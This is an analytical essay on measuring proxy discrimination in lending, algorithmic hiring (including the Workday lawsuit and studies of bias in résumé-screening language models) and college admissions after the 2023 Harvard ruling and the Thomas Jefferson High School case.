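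The FTC has withdrawn from disparate-impact cases, as Berry (2026) reported on August 7 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. This matters in lending because the FTC enforces the credit act against many nonbank lenders. Its withdrawal leaves private plaintiffs and the states to bring most such cases.

California's legislature responded by passing a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of its laws against discrimination in lending and housing. Place (2026) reported its passage on September 3 in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. The bill was then set to become law unless the governor vetoed it. Massachusetts had already shown in the Earnest case that a state can investigate a lender's algorithm without federal help.

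### Which uses survive

If regulators enforce only the ban on intentional discrimination, Fagan's comparison becomes much less useful. A lender that keeps a model with a proxy power of 0.08 when an equally accurate one scores 0.05 may not have intended to discriminate. The comparison could still help to show that a lender's explanation is false. Suppose a lender adds an input that strongly predicts national origin but doesn't help predict repayment. If its staff knew this and rejected an equally good model without the input, a court might infer that they wanted the input for its effect on immigrants.

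Fagan goes further and argues that knowingly using a superfluous proxy amounts to discrimination. The new rule may require more, and under *Feeney*, knowing about the effect on a group is not enough. A high score would therefore need supporting evidence, such as internal messages or an unexplained change to the model. The measure of proxy capacity would be more useful here than the total, because such a claim usually concerns one suspicious input.

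The full comparison is still useful in home lending. The Supreme Court's ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact remains in force, and the act applies to mortgages, refinancing and home improvement loans. Mortgage lenders also have the best data on race. A private plaintiff could use proxy power to find a promising alternative model. State laws that recognize disparate impact allow similar claims for other kinds of credit.

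Lenders can also keep testing their own models, but acting on the results is now riskier because the new rule covers proxies intended to give a group an advantage as well as those intended to harm one. A lender has a neutral explanation for removing an input that does nothing to predict repayment, but if it keeps a useful input and adjusts it to raise approvals for black applicants, it may have to defend that choice against a claim of intentional discrimination. Special-purpose credit programs are now a more limited alternative, since the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* confirms that for-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for them.

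## Using the measure in hiring

To compare two hiring tools by proxy power, an employer first needs a way to measure what each employee contributes. A lender can measure success by whether borrowers repay, but most employers have no comparable record for their staff.

### The résumé-screening example

Fagan avoids this difficulty by imagining an employer that knows how much profit each employee brings in. It receives thousands of résumés a day, and its algorithm predicts each candidate's annual profit in dollars. Some inputs describe the candidate, such as education, work history, military service and hobbies. Others describe how well the candidate would fit in, such as how many current employees went to the same school. The algorithm might predict $200,000 for a University of Michigan graduate who has worked in operations, served in the Army Corps of Engineers and plays the piano, but only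 $180,000 if the current staff strongly prefer colleagues with no operations experience.

The hiring algorithm picks 60 men and 40 women for 100 jobs when it uses undergraduate major, and 50 of each when it doesn't. Projected profit is $20 million either way, so Fagan would require the employer to stop using major.

The example doesn't mention how many men and women applied, and the answer can reverse the conclusion:

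| Applicants | Selected with major | Selected without major |
|---|---|---|
| 500 men, 500 women | 12% of men, 8% of women | 10% of men, 10% of women |
| 600 men, 400 women | 10% of men, 10% of women | 8.3% of men, 12.5% of women |

If 60 percent of the applicants are men, the version that uses major selects both sexes at the same rate, and dropping major results in a lower selection rate for men than for women.

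The example also shows that the removal method of calculating the score can miss an input's effect on who gets hired. If removing major does not reduce accuracy, this method gives major no importance, so major adds nothing to total proxy power even though it decides who gets at least ten of the jobs. To detect that effect, the analyst has to measure importance by how much an input changes the tool's choices, not by how much it improves predictions of profit.

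### If dropping the input costs $100 per employee

Under a strict reading of Fagan's rule, an employer may keep an input that adds only $100 a year per employee. If an applicant's major added that much, dropping it for 100 hires would cost $10,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of the projected $20 million.

A loss this small would be almost impossible to verify. It comes entirely from the jobs that go to different people. If there are ten such jobs, the new hires bring in an average of $1,000 less than the people they replace. Suppose employees' profit contributions have a standard deviation of $50,000. A comparison between two groups of ten would then have a standard error of about $22,000, and each group would need about 20,000 people to distinguish a $1,000 difference from chance.

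The result therefore depends on whether the plaintiff must prove that the two versions are equally profitable or the employer must prove that they are not, since whichever side has the burden will fail. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading of Title VII favors the employer, because it would reject any alternative whose effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Fagan's "practical equivalence" would favor the plaintiff.

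### Why hiring records are harder to use

An employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, but employers usually refuse a much larger share. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures from a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruiting software many large companies use. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through the software and made more than 27 million job offers, about 8 for every 100 applications.

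Missing records can also make an input look less useful than it is. Suppose half of all applicants have a relevant degree and half have strong practical skills, with no correlation between the two. Each adds $20,000 to profit, and the employer hires everyone who has at least one. Half of the employees with the degree also have the skills, so employees with the degree add $30,000 on average. Employees without the degree must all have the skills, so they add $20,000. The degree therefore appears to be worth $10,000, half its true value among applicants. An analyst who used only current employees' records to test the effect of dropping the degree as an input would underestimate the loss.

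The records that do exist may contain past bias. Managers' ratings are the obvious example, and using profit instead may not solve the problem, because managers also decide who gets the best clients. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool had this problem because it treated the company's past hiring as the measure of success. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, Amazon trained the model on a decade of hiring data in which it had mostly chosen men. The model learned to mark down résumés that mentioned all-women colleges.

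Measures of fit have a further problem, because they depend on who already works at the company. Suppose every applicant and employee lists one of two hobbies. Seventy percent of men and 30 percent of women list the first, and the rest list the second. The tool's fit score is the number of current employees who share the applicant's hobby:

| Current staff | Score for first hobby | Score for second hobby | Average for male applicants | Average for female applicants |
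|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 men, 20 women | 62 | 38 | 54.8 | 45.2 |
| 50 men, 50 women | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The hobbies reveal an applicant's sex equally well in both companies, but they give men an advantage only in the mostly male one. If that company then hires more men, the advantage grows. Fagan notes that an employer has to update these inputs after each hire, since a newcomer changes what the workforce prefers. The tool's proxy power would need updating too, and the same vendor software could have different proxy power scores at two employers.

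### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for disparate impact in hiring, the four-fifths rule, is based only on results. Under this rule, which comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978, a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. In the résumé example with 500 applicants of each sex, the version of the tool that uses major selects 12 percent of men and 8 percent of women. The ratio is 67 percent, so this version fails the test. Without major, the ratio is 100 percent.

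The four-fifths rule does not identify the cause of a gap in selection rates. Rates of 12 and 8 percent could come from college major, a fit score or a skills test that predicts performance well. An employer could analyze proxy power before using the tool to hire anyone, and the analysis could point to major. It could also reveal two proxies that work in opposite directions and leave the selection rates equal, in which case the tool would pass the four-fifths rule. But the four-fifths rule can be applied to a committee that meets in private, or to software whose inputs nobody outside the company can see.

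The ratio also does not reflect the number of applicants. If an employer hires 6 of 50 men and 4 of 50 women, the ratio is 67 percent, although a difference of two people could easily be chance. If it hires 6,000 of 50,000 men and 5,000 of 50,000 women, the ratio is 83 percent and the tool passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Fagan describes the threshold as arbitrary but occasionally useful, and notes that analysts typically use other statistical tests.

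Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes a similar threshold. The law would presume that a tool discriminates if the mutual information between its classifications and a protected characteristic exceeds that threshold. A plaintiff would not have to isolate the input responsible, which is often impossible when a disparity comes from many inputs working together.

This test measures the tool's output, so it is closer to the four-fifths rule than to proxy power. It is also insensitive when a tool rejects most people. With selection rates of 12 and 8 percent, knowing whether someone got the job removes only about 0.3 percent of the uncertainty about their sex. A legislature would have to set the threshold at about that level or lower to catch this disparity, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. The test would probably be more useful on the tool's detailed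 scores than on its yes-or-no decisions.

### Proxies in the text of a résumé

Undergraduate major is easy to delete when it is a separate column in a table, but a language model that reads the whole résumé may infer it from a list of courses, a club or a previous job title.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested for this kind of bias in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), using more than 500 real résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave the résumés names associated with black or white men or women and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then used three language models to measure how closely each résumé matched a job description, and treated the closest matches as selected.

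The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1 percent of the tests. They favored women's names in 11.1 percent and men's names in about 52 percent. In some comparisons, they disadvantaged résumés with black men's names every time. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they do not mean a white applicant had an 85 percent chance of selection.

Because only the names changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the models used them. But an employer can delete names fairly easily, and the experiment does not show how the models would treat résumés without them. It also tested models that compare texts, not newer ones that can write an assessment of a candidate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study that Swisher cites, found racial disparities in applicant-screening algorithms.

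Some proxies are harder to delete because they are also qualifications. Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff in the Workday lawsuit, lists Morehouse College, a historically black men's college, on his résumé. An analyst could replace Morehouse with a similar college and see whether the score changes. This would measure proxy use for that phrase, but the analyst would have to repeat the test for every other phrase that might matter. To measure proxy capacity, the analyst could train a second model to predict race from the résumé after removing the applicant's name and college.

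### What the Workday lawsuit could reveal

Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023. The plaintiffs cite rejections that arrived within hours as a sign that software made the decision. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce the make-up of those workforces. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

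The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14, 2026 to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027.

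The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application matches the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday argues that each customer chooses whether to turn these features on and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the decisions. Workday's argument matters because a plaintiff has to identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that leaving decisions to local managers did not amount to a common policy. Fagan assumes that using an algorithm counts as a policy, but acknowledges that the question is open.

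To calculate proxy power, the plaintiffs would need each applicant's inputs, score and group membership. A ruling on May 29, 2026 put most of this out of reach, at least from Workday itself. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain, the court decided three points:

- **Workday's bias tests are privileged.** Its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
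- **Workday does not control its customers' applicant data.** It therefore does not have to produce that data.
- **Workday must produce demographic records about its own workforce and hiring.** It uses the same AI tools as its customers, so these records may show whether it knew of possible disparities.

The third category might reveal an outcome gap, but would probably reveal little about which inputs caused it. The plaintiffs can still subpoena individual employers, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out, although some subpoenaed employers told them to ask Workday. Data from one employer also might not show how the tool behaves at another, since customers configure it differently.

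Proxy power is even harder to measure for age. Workday says the data produced so far contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age. An analyst could estimate age from graduation dates or years of experience, but these are also the inputs most likely to act as proxies for it. Testing them against an estimate built from them would be circular, as is testing zip code against race estimates based on location.

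Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been unsuccessful everywhere. A better test would compare all applicants' success rates by age at the same employers before and after they turned the features on.

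Fagan's comparison may not help the age claim anyway. Under the federal age-discrimination law, an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court said that this defense, unlike the one in Title VII, does not require asking whether the employer had a less discriminatory option. An alternative tool with lower proxy power would therefore help the race and sex claims much more.

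The case also deals directly with proxies. On June 22, 2026, the court allowed one plaintiff to argue that hiring tools can infer illness from "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, emphasize that the ruling only let the plaintiff add the allegation, and the plaintiff still has to prove it. A separate lawsuit, *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, alleges that a different vendor's software excluded black applicants by using schools, employment history and zip codes.

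### The EEOC's withdrawal

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case. It relied on its own guidance about AI hiring tools, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, the EEOC had not filed a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI.

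In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion now binds the agency to a much narrower reading of Title VII. The EEOC has also proposed to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. If they are withdrawn, plaintiffs could still present selection rates as evidence, but employers would no longer have the EEOC's 80 percent benchmark to check themselves against.

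### Illinois and California

State rules address proxies more directly. Illinois Public Act 103-0804, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. It separately forbids them "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes".

The zip code ban resembles Fagan's proposal to prohibit near-perfect substitutes, except that it names one input and sets no statistical threshold. The meaning of using a zip code "as a proxy" is also unclear. An employer might use zip codes to estimate commuting time, without intending to select by race, and still exclude mostly black applicants. If the phrase requires intent, the ban would rarely apply to a model that learned the pattern from data. An employer could also replace zip code with another location input that reveals nearly as much about race, although the state's general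 ban on discriminatory effects would still apply.

California's Civil Rights Council adopted a broader definition in regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act" (the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act). This is a definition of proxy capacity, and the regulations don't specify how close the correlation must be. An employer violates them only if it uses the proxy, or another selection criterion, in a way that discriminates, and it can still raise the usual defenses.

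These rules may also cover applicants who live outside California. In the June 2026 Workday ruling, the court allowed claims under the state's employment law because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. The court rejected the argument that allowing these claims would apply the law outside the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere.

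The California regulations also make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant evidence, including the quality of the tests, their results and the employer's response. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results remain privileged, but an employer that wants to rely on those results in court will probably have to disclose them.

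## Using the measure in admissions

A college might choose an input because it will change the racial makeup of the class. Lenders and employers do this less often. Fagan's score cannot show whether such a choice is lawful, because the score is the same whether the input brings in more members of a group or fewer.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA), the Supreme Court (2023) struck down the admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC), both of which considered applicants' race. Earlier rulings had allowed colleges to consider race within limits. The Court found that the programs had goals too vague to measure, used race against some applicants, relied on racial stereotypes and had no end date.

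Harvard argued that it counted race only in an applicant's favor. The Court replied that college admissions are "zero-sum", so a benefit for some applicants is a disadvantage for the others. It cited a finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1 percent.

UNC's expert testified that race explained only 1.2 percent of in-state admissions decisions and 5.1 percent of out-of-state ones. The testimony did not help UNC, which had evaluated more than 160,000 applicants in about five years. If the expert's figures are shares of variation, like R-squared, they are also a poor measure of how much race helped each person. Suppose a college admits 40 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of its applicants, and 20 percent of everyone else. Group membership doubles an applicant's chances but accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in decisions.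 A proxy with the same effect could fall under a 5 percent cap on explained variation.

Under the Court's ruling, a university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, but any benefit must be tied to a personal quality, such as the courage of someone who overcame discrimination. The Court also warned universities not to use essays to recreate the system it struck down.

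Fagan concludes that a college cannot use race itself as a stand-in for courage. Readers can see courage directly in an essay, and assuming that members of one race have more of it is a stereotype. But an essay might get the same score whether a reader is rewarding the courage it describes or the applicant's race. A college could check by comparing essays about courage in hardships related to race with essays that describe similar courage in other hardships. If only the essays that mention race earn a bonus, readers are probably rewarding race.

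### Narrow tailoring as the least proxy power

When a public body classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the body to show that its policy is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Fagan proposes treating a tool that uses proxies as narrowly tailored when no other tool achieves the same goal with less total proxy power. Fagan reasons that narrow tailoring and disparate-impact law are both meant to make decision-makers use a less harmful method if one exists.

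The Supreme Court objected that the universities' racial categories did not fit their goals. For instance, a university that counted only Hispanic students would prefer a class with 15 percent of its students from Mexico to one with 10 percent from several Latin American countries, although the second might be more diverse. A low proxy power score would not reveal this kind of mismatch.

A greater difficulty is that strict scrutiny does not apply to most neutral inputs. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023) that a challenger to a neutral policy must first prove both a disproportionate effect on a racial group and an intent to discriminate. Otherwise, the policy only has to be rationally related to a legitimate interest. A public college that uses grades with no racial aim therefore has no constitutional duty to look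 for an alternative with less proxy power. If it does have a racial aim, it must show a compelling interest before a court considers tailoring, and SFFA makes that difficult. Few cases would therefore depend on which tool had less proxy power.

Fagan's comparison fits better with disparate-impact claims under Title VI, but only the government could bring those claims, and the Education Department dropped its rule in July 2026.

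### High schools that reveal race

Fagan's main admissions example is a college whose algorithm uses each applicant's grades, test scores and high school. Fagan supposes that high school reveals race perfectly or almost perfectly for 20 percent of applicants. Fagan thinks a college that knew this would probably have to stop using high school, as in the case of the 100 applicants from segregated schools in a pool of 40,000.

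The measures of proxy capacity give very different results for the two cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that half of the applicants are black and half are white, that equal numbers attended all-black and all-white schools, and that every other school is evenly mixed:

| | 20 percent attended single-race schools | 100 of 40,000 attended single-race schools |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | 0.45 | 0.05 |
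| Share of the variation in race that high school accounts for | 20% | 0.25% |
| Highest concentration of one race in any school | 100% | 100% |

If high school accounted for 2 percent of the variation in admissions decisions, it would add about 0.009 to total proxy power in the first case and 0.001 in the second. Both figures are tiny, so Fagan's ban on near-perfect substitutes would prohibit an input that is almost harmless by his score.

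### Whether knowing use shows intent

Fagan argues that a college could be liable for intentional discrimination if it knowingly keeps such an input. Fagan reasons that if grades and test scores already predict academic success, an applicant's high school can add only information about race.

But an applicant's high school usually also helps the college interpret their grades. An average of 3.8 means more at a school where the typical student has 3.0 than at one where the typical student has 3.7, and the college cannot tell the difference without knowing the school. Fagan's argument applies only if the college has tested the model without high school and found that it predicts success equally well.

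An input can also reveal race and affect decisions without the college selecting by race. Suppose applicants come from ten all-black and ten all-white schools of the same size, and the college gives a bonus to applicants from the five schools in each group with the best physics courses. An applicant's high school perfectly predicts their race, but whether they get the bonus is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues' method would find no proxy use here, for the same reason it finds none when the bank approves one white area and one black area.

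The law is a further obstacle because under *Feeney*, the case about the preference for veterans, knowing about the effect on a group is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. Fagan cites a Supreme Court remark that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews. Intent is easy to infer in that example because there is hardly any other reason to tax yarmulkes, but admissions officers have ordinary reasons to look at an applicant's high school.

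Making liability depend on knowledge would also discourage colleges from measuring proxy power. A college that ran the test and learned that high school reveals race could then be liable for using it, while a college that never checked would be safer. In a footnote, Fagan proposes strict liability for near-perfect substitutes, regardless of intent. This would remove the incentive to avoid testing, but it would be a new rule rather than an application of the existing law on intent.

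As in lending, if a school knowingly keeps an input that adds nothing to the predictions, it is more persuasive to treat this as evidence of intent to discriminate than as an offense in itself.

### Inputs chosen to admit more of a group

Suppose a college gives equal bonuses to applicants whose parents did not attend college and to applicants whose parents are alumni. Being black has a correlation of 0.2 with being in the first group and −0.2 with being in the second, and each bonus accounts for 10 percent of the variation in decisions. If the analyst ignores the signs, each bonus adds 0.02 to total proxy power, and dropping either would lower the total by the same amount, even though the first helps black applicants and the second hurts them. The analyst therefore has to report the direction of each effect separately, as with the lending tools whose proxies cancel out.

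The main dispute about admissions after SFFA is whether the direction should matter legally. Those who say it should not argue that places are limited, so a college that picks an input to admit more black students knows it will admit fewer students of other races. The Supreme Court held that race can't be used this way openly, and added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". On this view, a neutral input chosen for its racial effect is just a less precise racial preference. Fagan also says that proxies can be abused in either direction.

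The opposing argument is that a preference for first-generation students treats white and black applicants in the same position identically. The Court's zero-sum reasoning was about a benefit that depended on race. Every admissions criterion, including grades, helps some applicants at the expense of others, so a limited number of places cannot by itself make a neutral criterion racial. The dissent in SFFA listed family income, speaking several languages and parents' education as factors that colleges could still consider. Fagan agrees that considering these factors is lawful even though they correlate with race, but acknowledges that choosing them to pursue racial diversity is more contested.

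Fagan cites law professor Sonja Starr's *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024) as a defense of pursuing diversity through neutral criteria. Hellman also defends such policies, because on her account a preference for first-generation students is not a proxy for race.

Fagan's method cannot settle this dispute because he sets intentions aside. He justifies this with a comparison from the ethics of war. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that 100 civilians will die, may be less culpable than one who deliberately kills 100 civilians, but a lawmaker should look for a precise missile that would kill only 50. This approach works when the harm is a side effect of another goal. When a college wants a different racial mix, the effect on race is the goal, and an alternative with less effect on race would not achieve it equally well. A court must first decide whether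 that goal is lawful, but Fagan assumes that it is.

### Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County

The leading case on this question is about Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a highly selective public school in Virginia. Until 2020, applicants paid a $100 fee and took three standardized tests, and most successful applicants came from a few middle schools. In 2019, 71.5 percent of TJ's students were Asian American. Ten or fewer black students received offers for the class that entered in 2020.

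The school board dropped the fee and the tests that year and adopted a new policy in December. Each public middle school in the area now gets places equal to 1.5 percent of its eighth graders. The remaining places, about 100, are open to all applicants. Evaluators consider grades, an essay, a description of the applicant's skills and four "experience factors": low family income, learning English, special education status and attending a middle school that has sent few students to TJ. They do not see applicants' names, race or sex.

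A group of parents called Coalition for TJ sued, claiming that the board had used these criteria as a proxy to reduce the number of Asian American students. These are the results from the policy's first year:

| | Share of applicants | Share of offers | Offers relative to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 48.59% | 54.36% | 1.12 |
| White | 23.86% | 22.36% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 10.95% | 11.27% | 1.03 |
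| Black | 10% | 7.9% | 0.79 |
| Multiracial or other | 6.6% | 4.91% | 0.74 |

The shares of offers come from the appeals court's opinion and add up to 100.8 percent, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.

The trial court found that the new policy had a substantial disparate impact on Asian American students, because their share of offers had been between 65 and 75 percent in each of the previous five years and fell under the new policy. The Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in May 2023. It compared each group's offers with its applications and found that Asian American students had done better than any other group. By that comparison, Black applicants would have a stronger claim than Asian American applicants, because they received offers at about 71 percent of the Asian American rate, which would fail the four-fifths rule used in hiring.

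Neither comparison is fully satisfactory. The before-and-after method assumes that the old policy was a fair standard, so almost any reform that changed the racial mix would look suspect. The appeals court's method ignores differences in qualifications. If Asian American applicants had stronger records on average, they could receive more than their share of offers and still lose places because of a policy aimed at them.

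The courts also disagreed about intent. The trial court reasoned that the board wanted more black and Hispanic students, and that this necessarily meant fewer Asian Americans. It relied on board members' comments about race and on projections of the racial effects of an earlier lottery proposal. The appeals court pointed out that the board had rejected the lottery, that the presentation of the new proposal contained no such projections, and that the board had resolved not to seek any particular racial mix. It found no evidence that the board wanted to harm Asian American applicants.

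It also noted that the Coalition had proposed its own policy, which the Coalition said would admit disproportionately more black and Hispanic students. If wanting that result makes a neutral policy unlawful, the Coalition's plan would have been unlawful too. Judge Heytens made a related point in a separate opinion, summarized in the law firm Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ*. He warned of "troubling consequences" if a neutral policy became unconstitutional because one group did somewhat worse than under the previous neutral policy, or because officials hoped to admit more students from other groups.

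The decision came a month before SFFA. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Coalition for TJ (2023) stressed that the number and proportion of Asian Americans admitted had fallen substantially. In a supporting brief, Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) argued that the appeals court's reasoning was incompatible with SFFA's warning about indirect discrimination. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, which left the decision in place but did not endorse it. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and called the appeals court's view of intent "patently incorrect and dangerous" (*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, 2024).

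Proxy power would not have resolved the case. Middle school and family income carry information about race, but standardized test scores do too, so both the old and new policies used proxies. Fagan's test could rank the policies only if they served the same goal equally well, but the board had changed the goal by deciding to draw students from more schools.

### What the new policy did to diversity and academic results

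TJ also provides some evidence about the effects of race-neutral preferences. In the first year, all 28 of Fairfax County's middle schools sent students to TJ, including eight whose students had received no offers the year before. The number of low-income Asian American students admitted rose from 1 to 51. Black students received about 8 percent of offers. The year before, no more than ten Black students had been admitted.

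These figures show that an admissions process can become more diverse without evaluators knowing anyone's race. An analyst cannot tell from them which change was responsible, because the board removed the fee and the tests when it introduced the new preferences, and nearly 1,000 more students applied. The preference for low-income students might have had little effect without the places reserved for each middle school. To separate these effects, an analyst could rerun the same applications, changing one rule at a time.

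The academic evidence is weaker. Applicants' average grades were the highest in five years, but that figure includes all applicants, not only those who received offers, and middle schools may grade differently. A proper test would follow the admitted students and compare their later results with those of earlier classes in the same courses, which is the kind of evidence Fagan's comparison requires.

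### The Justice Department's 2025 guidance on proxies

The federal government's position is that a proxy can be unlawful whether it helps or harms a group. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (July 29, 2025) covers universities and other organizations that receive federal money. It describes a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy when an organization intentionally uses it as a substitute for race, sex or another protected characteristic. This includes choosing the criterion because it correlates with the characteristic, or using it to advantage or disadvantage a group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used almost the same wording in its 2026 lending rule.

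The department gives several examples of criteria that might be unlawful proxies:

- asking job applicants about "lived experience" in a way that really evaluates their racial background
- recruiting in particular places mainly because of their racial makeup
- asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome, and favoring those whose obstacles are tied to race

It also warns against preferences for first-generation students or underserved areas if the purpose is to raise the participation of a racial group. The same preference would be acceptable for another purpose, so an input's correlation with race, whether 0.05 or 0.9, does not by itself determine whether using it is lawful.

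The guidance advises organizations to "rigorously evaluate and document" whether neutral criteria are proxies before using them. Measuring proxy capacity would be a natural way to do this, but acting on the result carries the same risk as in lending. If a college drops its preference for alumni's children to admit more black students, the change falls under the department's warning about trying to influence demographic representation. A college that uses proxy power therefore needs a written academic reason for each change.

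The department says its advice is nonbinding, and courts do not have to accept its reading of the law. That reading conflicts most sharply with the Fourth Circuit's, which looked for intent to harm Asian American applicants and did not treat a wish to admit more students from other groups as sufficient.

### Findings against universities in 2026

The government has since applied its view of proxies to application essays. In August 2026, the Justice Department accused Duke's law school of favoring black applicants, and Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said that using "diversity" essay questions to identify preferred races was still illegal (Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants*, 2026). The Justice and Education Departments also found that Berkeley's law school had preferred black applicants in 2024 and 2025 (Law360's *DOJ Says Berkeley Law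 Is Racially Biased In Admissions*). UNC settled a separate federal investigation by agreeing not to use race in admissions (Law360's *UNC Settles Fed Probe Over Admissions, Antisemitism*).

On October 1, the Justice Department (2026) announced similar findings against UCLA's law school. It said that the school's essay prompts were designed to draw out information about race, and that staff had told prospective applicants how to reveal their race in their answers. It also said that the school had rejected white and Asian applicants whose scores on the law school admissions test (LSAT) were the same as those of black and Hispanic applicants it accepted. These are an agency's findings rather than a court's, and the department says it will sue if negotiations fail.

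The alleged instructions to applicants would be direct evidence of intent if the department can prove them. The test scores are harder to interpret. A school that also considers grades and essays will admit some applicants and reject others with the same score, whatever their race. The average scores of admitted students can also differ between groups even when a school applies one cutoff to everyone. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least 165. If half of those admitted from one group score 165 and half score 175, their average is 170. If nine-tenths of those admitted from another group score 165 and the rest score 175, their average is 166.

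An analyst could measure the essays' proxy capacity in the same way as a résumé's. To test whether readers were rewarding race, the analyst could remove references to race from a sample of essays, leave the accounts of hardship and achievement intact, and ask admissions readers to score both versions without telling them the purpose. If black applicants' essays scored lower without the racial references, the readers were probably rewarding race. If the scores stayed the same, the school could argue that it was rewarding the personal qualities that SFFA allows it to consider.
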